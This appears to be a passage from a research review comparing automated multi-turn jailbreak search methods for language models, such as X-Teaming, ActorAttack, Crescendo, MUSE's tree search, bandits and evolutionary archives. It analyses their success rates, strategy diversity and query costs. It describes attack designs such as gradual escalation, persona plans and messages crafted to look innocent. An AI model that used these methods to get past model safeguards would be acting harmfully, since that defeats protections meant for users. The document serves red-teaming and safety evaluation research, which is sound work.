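| ActorAttack | 0.288 | 0.135 | 0.302 |
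| One SEMA attacker | not measured | 0.122 | 0.197 |

The single SEMA attacker, which is what a tester would normally run, ranks last on both of Song and colleagues' measures. SEMA's place between X-Teaming and ActorAttack comes from its pool of 14. X-Teaming's lead over ActorAttack is less secure. It is large among attacks on the same behaviour but disappears when Song and colleagues remove the topic from the embeddings and compare attacks across the whole benchmark. Only this second measure can detect an attacker reusing one script on many topics. All these figures are embedding distances, which reflect wording more than strategy.

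Pruning isn't necessarily the cause of low coverage in a beam search's results, because every branch uses the same attacker. If that attacker has one style, keeping all 40 prompts instead of ten would add little variety.

### The missing measurement

A literature search found no study that varies the beam width and counts the strategies tried, so the claim that pruning narrows them is argued but not yet measured. The closest work, *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), uses trees of conversations to train an attacker. It varies the depth from one to seven turns and the number of alternatives per turn, but its charts of both show success rates. Zhou and Arel's experiment with one to five branches, described earlier, also measures only success.

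Research on beam search in other fields supports the argument. *ETS* (2025) cites a finding by Beeching and colleagues that plain beam search produces too little variety when a language model searches for solutions to a problem. Splitting the beam into separate subtrees, so that one branch's descendants can't crowd out the others, gave more accurate answers at larger beam widths. In data mining, *Anytime Discovery of a Diverse Set of Patterns* (2016) reports that beam search returned a more redundant and less diverse set of patterns than a tree search that deliberately revisits less-explored branches.

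Attack searches may differ, because their attackers can rewrite a prompt completely at any step, which neither of those settings allows to the same degree. Narrowing might also reduce ASR only slightly. Zhang and colleagues found that repeated runs of Crescendo's way of writing messages, which follows one fixed strategy, reached a high success rate in fewer runs than X-Teaming's pool of different strategies. Random variation within one strategy can evidently be enough to break a target, although the developer then finds fewer weaknesses to fix.

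## Does planning several different attacks in advance widen the search?

A planned search branches only at the root of the tree, with one branch per plan. The attacker writes several plans for the same behaviour before the first message is sent, and the program then follows each plan in its own conversation. Ten plans of seven turns take 70 messages if none of them needs rewriting.

This avoids two ways a beam narrows. Conversations that follow different plans don't descend from the same opening message, whereas two survivors of the five-turn beam described earlier did so 43% of the time by chance alone. The program also never ranks one plan against another, so a plan that starts slowly still gets all its turns. The drawback is that the attacker chooses the plans before the target has replied to anything. If all ten rely on an idea that this target always resists, they will all fail for the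 same reason.

### How X-Teaming makes and uses plans

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the attack among four components. One of them, a planner, writes attack plans in sets of ten and receives the earlier sets as input so that it can avoid repeating them. Each plan contains a persona, a setting, a general approach and an outline of how the conversation will move from a neutral topic to the behaviour being tested. Five sets give 50 candidate plans, of which the main experiments use ten per behaviour.

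An attacker model then writes each message from the plan, the conversation so far and the latest scores. The judge, here called the verifier, scores every reply from 1 to 5, and a 5 ends the search. If the score falls from one turn to the next, a prompt optimiser rewrites the message up to four times. It uses TextGrad, a method in which a language model criticises a text and then revises it in response.

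X-Teaming gives each plan up to seven turns and abandons it only when those turns are used up. If the plan's outline runs out sooner, the planner extends it, keeping the same persona and setting.

In X-Teaming as Rahman and colleagues published it, the attack moves to the next turn whenever the score is at least as high as on the previous turn, so a plan can open with three harmless questions that all score 1. The version that Zhang and colleagues tested requires each turn to beat the best score so far, so the second and third questions would each trigger retries. Zhang and colleagues' results for X-Teaming's control rule therefore come from a search that retries more often on slow plans than the published one.

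With ten plans, X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3% of HarmBench test behaviours against GPT-4o and 98.1% against DeepSeek V3, with GPT-4o as the judge. The abstract highlights 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that result comes from a larger search with 50 plans, ten turns and five rewrites. The same search reached only 67.9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rahman and colleagues list 66.5% on that model for ActorAttack, which by default makes three attacks of at most five messages each.

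### Different plans or just more attempts?

Rahman and colleagues varied the number of plans used to attack a version of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training. The success rate rose from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with 40, and did not rise further with 50. They take this as a sign that the attack needs sufficiently varied strategies. But 40 plans also give the attack four times as many attempts as ten. If four batches of ten were independent and every behaviour equally hard, the success rate would rise to 1 − 0.293⁴, or about 99%, even if the later batches added no variety.

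The test was probably small, since the two percentages match 29 and 40 successes out of 41 behaviours. Its results are also hard to reconcile with the main results, where ten plans broke the same model on 91.8% of test behaviours. Either the ablation's other settings were weaker or its behaviours were harder.

Zhang and colleagues' low-budget setting provides a second test. It cuts X-Teaming from ten plans to one and ActorBreaker from five lines of attack to one. By each attack's own judge, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 87.9% to 71.7% on GPT-4o and from 56.6% to 31.8% on GPT-5, while ActorBreaker lost more than half its successes on both models. The setting also cut the message limit from 50 to 10, but Crescendo, which doesn't use advance plans, held up under the same cut, as noted earlier. So starting over with a new plan probably matters more than having extra messages.

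Neither experiment compares ten different plans with ten attempts at one plan, which would show whether variety helps. The attack may also not get through all ten plans. In Zhang and colleagues' larger setting, a plan with five turns and three retries per turn can take 20 messages, so a resistant target may use up the 50 messages allowed during the third plan.

X-Teaming's plans look varied, with an average embedding distance of 0.702, compared with 0.278 for ActorAttack's. For the messages, the distances given earlier were 0.466 and 0.288, so X-Teaming's distance is 2.5 times ActorAttack's for plans but 1.6 times for messages. Part of this drop may occur because a plan names its persona and setting outright, and changing those moves the embedding a long way even if the underlying approach is the same.

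### Other sources of variety at the root

ActorAttack, later also called ActorBreaker, varies its attacks by starting from different people and things connected with a harmful topic. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li et al., 2024) bases the method on actor-network theory, a sociological theory that treats people and objects alike as parts of a network. The method sorts these connections into six types by role, such as creating, spreading or regulating the harmful content. For each behaviour, a model fills in the types with specific names, and the attack picks three. It then writes up to five questions leading from each name to the behaviour, guessing the target's replies as it goes. An optional step adjusts the questions during the real conversation. If the target replies that it doesn't know the answer, the program drops that attempt and starts a new one.

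The three attacks together succeeded on an average of 77.7% of HarmBench behaviours across six targets. Ren and colleagues also report that, on GPT-4o, the six types used separately had success rates from 32% to 52%, with an average of 44%, while the full method reached 84.5%. Three independent attempts at 44% would reach 1 − 0.56³, or about 82%. Repeating one approach usually does worse than independent attempts would, so some actors may succeed where others fail. This is only weak evidence, because the figures for single types are all even numbers, which suggests a sample of 50 behaviours instead of the full benchmark.

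*PLAGUE* (Bhuiya, Aggarwal and Purwar, 2025) bases its plans on past successes. It starts with a library of two strategies adapted from Crescendo, then adds the strategy and questions from each successful attack, filed under the behaviour it targeted. For a new behaviour, the planner receives two stored strategies as examples, preferably ones that worked on similar behaviours, and writes a single two-step plan.

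They added the parts one at a time to GOAT, with six messages per attempt and two attempts per behaviour. On OpenAI's o3, planning without the library left the success rate almost unchanged (59.0% to 58.2%), and adding the library raised it to 66.2%. On Claude Opus 4.1, planning raised the rate from 25.7% to 31.0%, and the library added less than a point.

A library of successes is a form of exploitation, so it might narrow the attacks. Bhuiya and colleagues replaced their planner and library with ActorBreaker's planner. Embedding diversity rose by about 15% but stayed below ActorBreaker's own, and they describe the loss of success as negligible. A negligible loss doesn't fit their separate test on Claude Opus 4.1 with Crescendo writing the final messages, where ActorBreaker's planner reached 39.1% success and their own reached 46.7%. Since the planner and the library changed together, it's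 unclear from the diversity result which of them had been narrowing the attacks.

The success rate may also depend on the order of the test set, because the attacker's library is fuller for later behaviours than for earlier ones.

FERRET, a system from Meta, doesn't start from a list of behaviours. In *FERRET*, Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues (2026) give the attacker only a broad policy, such as a ban on privacy violations, and let it find its own ways in. They call the three parts of the search expansions:

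- Horizontal expansion writes new opening messages, using a log of which earlier openings worked.
- Vertical expansion continues each opening into a conversation, choosing a technique at every turn.
- Meta expansion lets the attacker invent techniques that are not on its list.

Horizontal expansion is the part of FERRET that branches at the root. Against Llama 4 Maverick, 21.7% of FERRET's three-turn conversations succeeded, compared with 18.1% for GOAT, which received the same policies but had no such log. FERRET's attacks were also a little more diverse (0.252 against 0.226). These success rates look low next to the other figures here, but the two can't be compared because these are shares of 3,900 conversations, not of behaviours.

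The log raises the same problem as PLAGUE's library. FERRET's success rate was 33.0% when the attacker received only successful openings as examples, compared with 21.7% when it received a random mixture of successes and failures. Mehrabi and colleagues don't report the diversity of the successes-only version, so we can't tell how much variety it lost. They also don't test meta expansion separately.

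### A separate beam for each persona

Planning at the root can also be combined with a beam. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) run a separate TAP search for each of six personas and give each persona two attack-strategy descriptions from a list of 12. The search trees refine prompts rather than extend conversations. Each persona's beam is pruned separately, so one persona's high-scoring prompts can't crowd out those of the others.

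With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, the success rate against the open model GPT-OSS 120B rose from 57.7% for ordinary TAP to 97.3%. Some of that gain comes from the larger search, because six beams can send up to six times as many messages as one. Adding strategy descriptions to ordinary TAP, without personas, accounted for 34.7 points of the 39.6-point gain. Personas mainly increased the number of working prompts found for each behaviour, by 1.42 on average.

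Morasso and colleagues also classified the working prompts by strategy. TAP's successes relied heavily on role-play, while the persona version's were spread more evenly across strategies. The chi-square statistic, which is zero when every strategy is equally common, was 6.38 for TAP and 1.87 for the persona version. This classification is better evidence about strategies than an embedding distance, but the design favours the persona version because its attackers worked from the same list that supplied the labels. A further limitation is that GPT-OSS 120B was the target, the judge and the model that assigned the labels.

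The search stops as soon as any persona succeeds. This saves queries, but the count then favours strategies that work quickly. A persona that needed eight rounds would not appear in the count if another succeeded in two.

### One strategy sampled many times

The strongest challenge to planning comes from a test by Zhang and colleagues of whether a pool of strategies is necessary. One method wrote its messages as X-Teaming does and used a different plan from the pool in every run. The other wrote them as Crescendo does, with one fixed strategy, so its runs differed only by chance. They set Crescendo's temperature to 1.2 to increase the randomness. Both methods used the same rewriting method and control rule, both taken from X-Teaming.

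Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 15 runs and dropped each behaviour as soon as a run succeeded on it. Crescendo reached a high success rate in fewer runs, but X-Teaming caught up as it worked through its plans, and the two ended with similar success rates. They conclude that a fixed strategy with random sampling can cover the space of attacks effectively.

They also measured how similar the messages from different runs were, using embeddings. Higher numbers mean less variety:

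| Target | Method | First turn | Average over all turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Crescendo, one strategy | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | X-Teaming, pool of plans | 0.756 | 0.784 |
| GPT-4o | Crescendo, one strategy | 0.811 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4o | X-Teaming, pool of plans | 0.772 | 0.809 |

The pool made the opening messages slightly more varied, but most or all of the difference disappeared over the whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that conversations with different openings converge as they approach the same harmful behaviour. This fits the drop in X-Teaming's diversity between plans and messages, and FERRET's diversity scores of 0.275 for single messages and 0.252 for three-turn conversations.

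This makes it doubtful that planning widens the search as much as one would expect from the number of plans. The two methods may still differ in how many strategies they use, because embeddings respond more to topic than to strategy, as Song and colleagues found, and all conversations about one behaviour end up on the same topic. Two conversations could therefore have similar embeddings at turn five even if they used different strategies.

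### Equal success and unequal coverage

The success curves are even less informative about strategies, because testing on each behaviour stops after the first success. Suppose the first plan works on 60 of 100 behaviours. The other 14 plans then run only on the remaining 40, so it remains unknown whether they would also have worked on the 60. A target with one weakness could therefore produce the same curve as a target with 15.

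The comparison also changes how messages are written, as well as where the variety comes from. Crescendo's way of writing messages was the strongest in Zhang and colleagues' component tests, so it may have kept up with the pool of plans because it writes better messages, and a pool might have helped it too. Running Crescendo's method with and without X-Teaming's plans would separate the two effects. The "one fixed strategy" may also count as several in the finer sense that Song and colleagues use, since gradual escalation can pass through a historical question in one run and a fictional one in the next. The fixed strategy might therefore have good coverage, but the experiment didn't measure it.

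An earlier result shows how far success and coverage can come apart. Ren and colleagues built a safety-training set from ActorAttack's conversations, and Rahman and colleagues report how three attacks fared against Llama 3 8B with and without that training:

| Attack | Original model | After training on ActorAttack's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 60.0% | 12.0% |
| ActorAttack | 79.0% | 21.4% |
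| X-Teaming | 85.5% | 91.8% |

Before the training, ActorAttack and X-Teaming were 6.5 points apart, so a developer might reasonably have treated them as interchangeable tests. Afterwards they were 70 points apart. The training protected the model against the attack it was based on and against Crescendo, but gave no protection against X-Teaming.

X-Teaming's wider range of plans is one possible reason. Another is persistence, since X-Teaming had ten plans and up to four rewrites whenever a score fell, while ActorAttack's standard setting has three attempts. Crescendo's 12.0% doesn't predict how the version in Zhang and colleagues' test would do, because that version had up to 15 runs and X-Teaming's rewriting method. Zhang and colleagues did not try the same kind of repair with their own two methods, which would mean training the target on one method's successful attacks and checking how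 many of the other's still worked.

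## How can a search be made to spend effort on untried branches?

Planning divides the query budget before the target has replied to anything, and a greedy beam never returns to a branch it has dropped. A search can avoid both problems by keeping every branch and recording how often it has tried each one and what reward it got on average. An upper-confidence rule combines these two numbers by adding a bonus to branches with few visits:

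score = mean reward + c × √(ln N ÷ n).

Here n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number of visits to the point it starts from, ln is the natural logarithm, and c is a constant the tester chooses. The search follows the branch with the highest score.

Suppose a conversation has two possible continuations, A and B, and the search has made ten visits in total.

| Branch | Mean reward | Visits | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 0.2 |
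|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 8 | 1.04 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.46 |

At c = 1, the bonus is 0.54 for A and 1.07 for B, so the search picks B although its mean is only half as high. At c = 0.2, B's larger bonus doesn't make up for its lower mean, and the search picks A. The choice switches from A to B when c rises above about 0.47.

The bonus shrinks as a branch gets more visits. If c = 1 and the next two visits to B both earn a reward of 0, B's score falls to 0.91 and the search goes back to A. Each visit to A then raises N, which raises B's bonus. If A's mean stays at 0.5, B gets another visit after six more visits to A.

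### Monte Carlo tree search over a dialogue

Monte Carlo tree search applies this rule at every level of a tree and estimates rewards by playing branches forward with random moves. In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use it to test models over conversations of up to five turns. They take the rule, known as UCT, from a 2006 paper by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári. Before the search starts, a model lists possible moves for the behaviour, such as bringing up a related subject or asking about one harmless-looking part of the request. The search then repeats four steps:

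1. **Selection.** Starting from the empty conversation, the program follows the highest-scoring branch at each turn until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** It draws a move at random, the attacker turns the move into a message, and the target replies. The longer conversation becomes a new node.
3. **Simulation.** The program continues from the new node with randomly drawn moves until the attack succeeds or the conversation reaches five turns.
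4. **Backpropagation.** The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The program adds it to the total of every node on the path back to the start, and adds 1 to each node's visit count.

After each new turn, the program checks for success by sending the target the conversation so far with the original request, and GPT-4o scores the answer for safety. The request and its answer don't enter the history, so a refusal at this point doesn't affect later turns. Like deleting a refused exchange, this works only if the tester's program supplies the history.

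Playing each branch to the end helps approaches that start slowly. In the earlier invented example, a simulation that ran the slow approach through turn five would find the success that the greedy beam missed and credit it to the opening message. It would need only a verdict on whether the attack succeeded, not the intermediate scores, which were weak predictors.

The drawback is the number of target queries. Each new turn takes two, one for the attacker's message and one for the check, so one pass through the four steps takes up to ten, or up to four if it starts from a node three turns deep. The earlier five-turn beam used 80 queries, enough for only eight full passes from the start. The attacker's list has at least ten moves, so eight passes could not try every opening even once.

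Under a success-or-failure reward, every branch has a mean of 0 until the first success. The rule then always picks the least-visited branch, so the search explores evenly and has nothing to exploit. The mean affects the choice only if the search continues after a success, but a tester who wants only an attack success rate (ASR) can stop at the first one.

### How much of MUSE's success comes from its tree?

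Against five targets on HarmBench, MUSE succeeded on an average of 37.8% of behaviours, compared with 20.9% for ActorAttack and 13.9% for Chain of Attack. However, the baselines seem to have underperformed, since ActorAttack reached only 19.5% on GPT-4o here but 84.5% in its original evaluation. The attacker models also differed, with GPT-4o writing the baselines' messages and an open model without safety training writing MUSE's.

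The number of model calls suggests that the tree search contributed little to MUSE's successes. Yan and colleagues report an average of 5.2 calls per successful attack on Llama 3 70B and 7.5 on GPT-4o. A single pass can take ten target queries, not counting calls to the attacker and judge, so many successes must have come in the first pass, when the selection rule had no statistics. Only the attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averaged 26.1 calls per success, clearly needed several passes, and MUSE succeeded on just 6% of behaviours against that model.

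In the ablation, removing any one kind of move lowered the success rate on Llama 3 8B from 35.8% to between 29% and 31%. The ablation didn't replace UCT with random selection, so how much UCT contributes is unknown.

The tree's averages may be more useful for repairing a target. Conversations that pass through an early turn with a high mean often end in failure, even if the reply at that turn is harmless. Yan and colleagues trained models to give safer replies at these turns as well as at the final failures. On Qwen2.5 7B, this cut ActorAttack's success rate from 57.0% to 14.5%, compared with 38.5% after standard preference training. The published threshold for a risky turn is 5, which can't be right because a mean of zeros and ones can't exceed 1.

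### Shorter simulations and graded rewards

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVAShield*, apply Monte Carlo tree search to models that accept images as well as text. They select branches with PUCT, a relative of the upper-confidence rule. Its common form is

score = mean reward + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n),

where P is a prior, an estimate of how promising the branch is before anyone has tried it. With c = 1 and equal priors of 0.5, A scores 0.68 and B 0.78, so the search still picks B. If the priors are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the scores are 0.78 and 0.46, and it picks A. A good prior saves queries when there are too many branches to try each one. A prior that reflects the attacker's habits would lead the search back to familiar approaches.

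Their simulations are also shorter. After adding a new turn, the program plays up to k more turns and stops there, even if nothing has succeeded. The judge scores all the replies so far on a scale of 1 to 5, and the reward is the last score rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

reward = (last score − 1) ÷ 4.

If two simulations of a branch both end at a score of 2, the branch has a mean of 0.25, the same as B in the example. In MUSE, the mean of two visits can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

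One pass takes up to k + 1 target queries, so at most three if k = 2. The graded reward also lets the search tell branches apart before anything has succeeded, which should help against resistant targets. But it makes the search depend on intermediate scores again, and a short simulation can still miss a slow approach. In the invented example, two turns after the opening, the quick approach scores 4 and the slow one scores 3. One turn later the scores are 4 and 7, so the search needs k = 3 to prefer the slow approach.

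Huang and colleagues used the search to build training data for a moderation model, not to evaluate a target model. They kept several successful paths per request because different paths can reveal different failures. After screening, they had 756 unsafe dialogues from 348 harmful requests, or about two per request.

### A bandit that picks what to try next

Tree search learns about a branch only by visiting it or its descendants. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, by Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), uses a method that can also rate combinations it has never tried. It treats testing as a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. Each trial is single-turn, ending with the target's reply to one message, so there is no history or tree, and the results don't show how a target behaves in a long conversation.

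Each option combines one of about 50,000 harmful requests with one of about 13,000 tactics, both collected in earlier work. In each trial, the program draws 500 combinations at random, and a small neural network estimates how likely each is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is. The uncertainty is higher for combinations unlike those already tried. The program then uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each combination from a bell curve, with the estimate as its mean and the uncertainty as its spread, and picks the combination with the highest value. The attacker writes a message from that combination, the target replies, and the network learns from the verdict.

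The spread of the curve encourages exploration, as the bonus does in UCT. Suppose the network predicts 0.5 for one combination and 0.25 for another. If both curves have a standard deviation of 0.05, the weaker combination gets the higher draw about once in 5,000 times. If the weaker combination's standard deviation is 0.4 and the other's is 0.1, it gets the higher draw 27% of the time. The setting λ (lambda) controls the spread, and lower values mean less exploration.

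The table shows the results of 10,000 trials against Llama 3 70B. The rates that follow are shares of messages, not of behaviours as in the usual ASR.

| Version | Successful attacks | Different requests among them | Different tactics among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 876 | 864 | 876 |
| Bandit, λ = 1 | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 |
| Bandit, λ = 0.01 | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 |

With less exploration, the bandit had nearly three times as many successes but covered fewer requests, using each successful request about four times on average. It also found more tactics, partly because it had more successes to find them in. The tactics are also finely divided. When Zymet and colleagues grouped the λ = 1 bandit's successful tactics by meaning, they found nine families.

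Zymet and colleagues faced the same trade-off with Mistral 7B, a weaker target. With one tactic per attack, λ = 0.01 gave the highest success rate, about 78% by the end of the run, but the bandit repeated its requests more. They therefore chose λ = 0.1 for their main experiment on Mistral 7B, in which 56.7% of the 10,000 attacks succeeded, but kept λ = 0.01 for the two Llama targets. Replacing Thompson sampling with an upper-confidence rule gave a similar success rate, about 75% at the end of the run, which suggests that the amount of exploration matters more than the choice of rule.

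In a separate test on HarmBench, a trained bandit reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.4% against Llama 3 70B, compared with the 24.4% listed for TAP. But the bandit's figure is an ASR@150, which allows up to 150 attempts per behaviour.

### Archives that keep the best attack of each kind

Bandits and tree searches still compare all branches on a single scale. A quality-diversity archive has a separate place for each kind of attack and compares a new attack only with others of its kind, so an improvement in one kind can't push out the best attack of another. In the invented example, an archive that separated slow from quick approaches would have kept both.

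Rainbow Teaming, an earlier archive for single messages, defined kinds of attack with a grid of risk categories and attack styles. In *EvoFlint*, Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) argue that styles of multi-turn attack don't divide neatly into a fixed list. They keep the risk categories, six in all, but replace the list of styles with a measure of distance. Each strategy in the archive is a plan divided into phases, each with an objective and a number of turns. A strategy is novel if the embedding of its description lies far from those of its nearest neighbours in the same category. A new strategy is added if no existing one beats it on both novelty and performance relative to its neighbours. The archive can therefore keep a weak strategy that is unlike the others, and it usually excludes yet another near-copy of a strong one.

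Performance has two parts, the share of test conversations that end in a violation and the highest severity score of any reply. A strategy that fails every time but draws partial compliance outranks one that the target always refuses, which gives the search something to improve when the target is hard. But a single overrated reply can inflate the highest of up to 30 scores.

In each of five generations, a model produces new strategies by revising old ones, combining two of them, or, for a tenth of the candidates, inventing one from scratch. The search tests 15 candidates per category per generation, each in three conversations of up to ten turns. That makes 1,350 conversations and at most 13,500 messages per target, or about 85 messages for each of the 159 HarmBench behaviours. Strategies can be reused across behaviours in their category, so the search spreads these messages over the whole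 benchmark.

| Target | EvoFlint | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.3% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.7% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 20.2% |

Both systems used the same attacker model, but the comparison has gaps. Qiao and colleagues stopped the test when X-Teaming had finished only 94 of the 159 behaviours on Claude and 155 on GPT-5.4, and the two systems had no common query budget. They also don't say whether the search developed its strategies on behaviours outside the final test.

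The success rates by category are more informative than the averages. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, EvoFlint succeeded on 91% of cybercrime behaviours, 9% of those involving illegal activity, and none involving chemical or biological harm. On GPT-5.4, the rates for the same categories were 88%, 36% and 47%. A developer who knew only Claude's average of 35.8% would miss that it failed nearly all the cybercrime tests. The 0% is less certain, since another search might find a successful attack.

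This map shows which harms get through, but not how many strategies work. The archive for GPT-4o contained 39 strategies, between four and ten per category. Qiao and colleagues wanted to test whether the resulting conversations were diverse, but they describe the archive instead of reporting a diversity score. Their distance measure also compares descriptions of plans rather than messages, and X-Teaming's plans differed more from each other than its messages did.

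### Using a tree to train the attacker

A tester can also explore before attacking the target, by training an attacker model on a tree of conversations. DialTree, the system in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, trains an 8-billion-parameter attacker against Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. At each turn, the attacker writes four different messages for every open conversation, up to a depth of five turns. A conversation earns a reward of 1 if any reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the attacker more likely to produce the conversations that scored higher than the rest of their group.

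DialTree removes messages in the wrong format and conversations that have gone off topic. If too many remain, it keeps a random selection, whereas a greedy beam would keep the highest-scoring ones. A conversation therefore isn't dropped because its first reply looks harmless. The TAP experiments did not include random pruning, and the DialTree experiments did not compare it with ranking by score.

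Removing both the off-topic and format checks lowered the success rate by an average of 25 points across three targets, while replacing the tree with separate conversations lowered it by 9.8 points.

The paper also measures how varied the training conversations were, using the amount of wording they share (lower is more varied):

| Messages per open conversation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
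| Shared wording | 0.554 | 0.221 | 0.160 | 0.269 |

Variety increased as the number of messages rose to four, then fell with eight because the attacker began producing messages with similar meanings. More branching therefore doesn't guarantee more exploration if all the branches come from one attacker. Shared wording and embedding distance are both only weak evidence about strategies.

At test time the attacker does not use tree search and holds one conversation of at most five turns. It succeeded on an average of 81.5% of HarmBench behaviours across 12 targets, including 71% on Claude Sonnet 4, where X-Teaming reached 9.5%. These low query counts exclude the messages sent during training, all of which went to the small model. The results do show that an attacker can apply what it learned to stronger targets.

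### Learning what a turn is worth later

MUSE estimates the value of a turn by playing the conversation forward, which requires querying the target every time. *There are Levels to It*, by Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), trains a model called a critic to estimate that value from the conversation so far. Once trained, the critic needs no extra target queries to make an estimate.

The attacker has two levels, which makes this hierarchical reinforcement learning. A high-level policy chooses a guide for the next message, such as a style or a subject, and a low-level policy writes the message word by word. The critic estimates the value of a guide g in a conversation s as the average of

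harm of the reply − harm of the attacker's own message + γ × value of the next state.

The last term is the forecast, discounted by γ as in the earlier formula for V*. Subtracting the harm of the attacker's message favours messages that look innocent.

During training, the low-level policy writes several candidate messages. The program usually sends the one the critic rates highest, but with a small probability ε (epsilon) it makes a different choice. This is simpler than an upper-confidence rule because it ignores how often each option has been tried.

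On HarmBench, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini on 41.0% of behaviours within five turns when the target received the whole conversation. The best of the seven other methods reached 20.0%, and X-Teaming reached 2.0%. Belaire and colleagues label these figures ASR@5, where the 5 refers to turns, not separate attempts. In a test of up to 30 turns, their attacks had an average embedding distance of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for X-Teaming, even though training didn't reward diversity.

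Some of that variety probably comes from the guides. Without the high-level policy, the distance fell to 0.55 and the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 95.0% to 35.0%. Removing the policy takes out both the guides and the critic's estimate of their value, so the comparison doesn't show how much the forecasts contribute.

The definition of success may also inflate both the success and diversity figures. The reward comes from Llama Guard's estimate that a reply is unsafe, and a conversation counts as a success if any reply is toxic, even if it doesn't provide what the behaviour asked for. An attacker could therefore raise both figures by drifting to an easier subject.

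## With a fixed number of queries, does depth or breadth find more failures?

A tester with 60 queries for a behaviour can use them for one long conversation, ten short ones, or a branching search whose conversations share their openings. The simplest way to add breadth is to restart. If each of n independent runs succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, by the formula given earlier for repeated attempts.

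Zhou and Arel list success rates for one attempt and for ten attempts on JailbreakBench, which makes it possible to test this formula:

| Attack | Target | One attempt | Ten attempts, by the formula | Ten attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | GPT-4 | 31.7% | 97.8% | 70.9% |
| GOAT | GPT-4 | 46.6% | 99.8% | 87.9% |
| Crescendo | Llama 3.1 70B | 28.0% | 96.3% | 77.0% |
| GOAT | Llama 3.1 70B | 55.0% | almost 100% | 91.0% |

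The formula, which assumes every behaviour is equally hard, predicts that ten runs of Crescendo against GPT-4 would all fail on about 2% of behaviours. They all failed on 29%, about what the formula predicts for three runs.

### Why each restart finds less than the last

The formula uses a single p for all behaviours, but some are much harder than others. The first run succeeds mostly on the easy ones, so the remaining behaviours get harder on average with each run.

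Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this by giving each behaviour its own p. They draw these values from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average p is α ÷ (α + β). For large N, the success rate with N attempts is approximately

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)

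and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The share of behaviours that have never failed is therefore C × N^(−α), and α determines how fast it shrinks. A low α means that many behaviours have a p close to zero. (At one point the paper describes a small α as making the risk grow quickly, which is the reverse of what its own formula implies.)

Crescendo's two GPT-4 figures fit this model with α ≈ 0.47 and β ≈ 1.02. If every earlier run on a behaviour has failed, the chance of success is then 32% on the first run, 19% on the second, 9% on the fifth and 4% on the eleventh. Doubling the number of runs succeeds on only about 28% of the remaining behaviours, and even 100 runs would succeed on only about 90% of all behaviours. Because the model has two parameters and was fitted to two figures, the fit illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

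Feng and colleagues tested whether 100 attempts per behaviour could predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, using three single-turn attacks on two targets and 159 HarmBench behaviours. Their predictions differed from the measured rates by 1.7 points on average. Putting each behaviour's observed success rate into the restart formula gave predictions that were off by 12 points. That method sets p to zero for any behaviour with no success in 100 attempts, so it predicts that attacks will never succeed on those behaviours.

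The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts, so the best attack on a single attempt may not be the best over many. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalisation had a lower success rate on one attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that weakens the target's refusals. By 15 attempts the random attack had overtaken ADV-LLM, and at 1,000 its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

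The success rates at 1,000 attempts may be too high because false successes accumulate as the judge scores more replies. This doesn't affect the explanation of why the rates flatten.

### Tree search and restarts at similar cost

The fair comparison for Tempest's single attempt of about 48 queries is GOAT's ten attempts, which use 60. On that basis, Tempest leads by 97.0% to 87.9% against GPT-4 and by 100% to 91.6% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Against Llama 3.1 70B it leads by only 92.0% to 91.0%, a difference of one behaviour out of the 100 in JailbreakBench.

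The query counts also make GOAT look more expensive than it needs to be. Zhou and Arel give Tempest's count as an average per successful attack, while the 60 for GOAT is the cost of running all ten attempts. A tester would stop after the first success. Since 46.6% of first attempts succeed, the average cost is at most

0.466 × 6 + 0.534 × 60 ≈ 35 queries per behaviour.

GOAT may therefore use fewer queries on average than the other method, although it finds fewer failures. Fitting the Beta model to GOAT's two GPT-4 figures suggests that GOAT would need about 55 restarts to reach 97%. That would take up to 330 queries on the hardest behaviours but only about 35 on average, because the model would fail early on most behaviours. This estimate extrapolates from two numbers, so it is too rough to reverse the comparison, but it shows that the answer can depend on whether a tester counts average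 or maximum queries.

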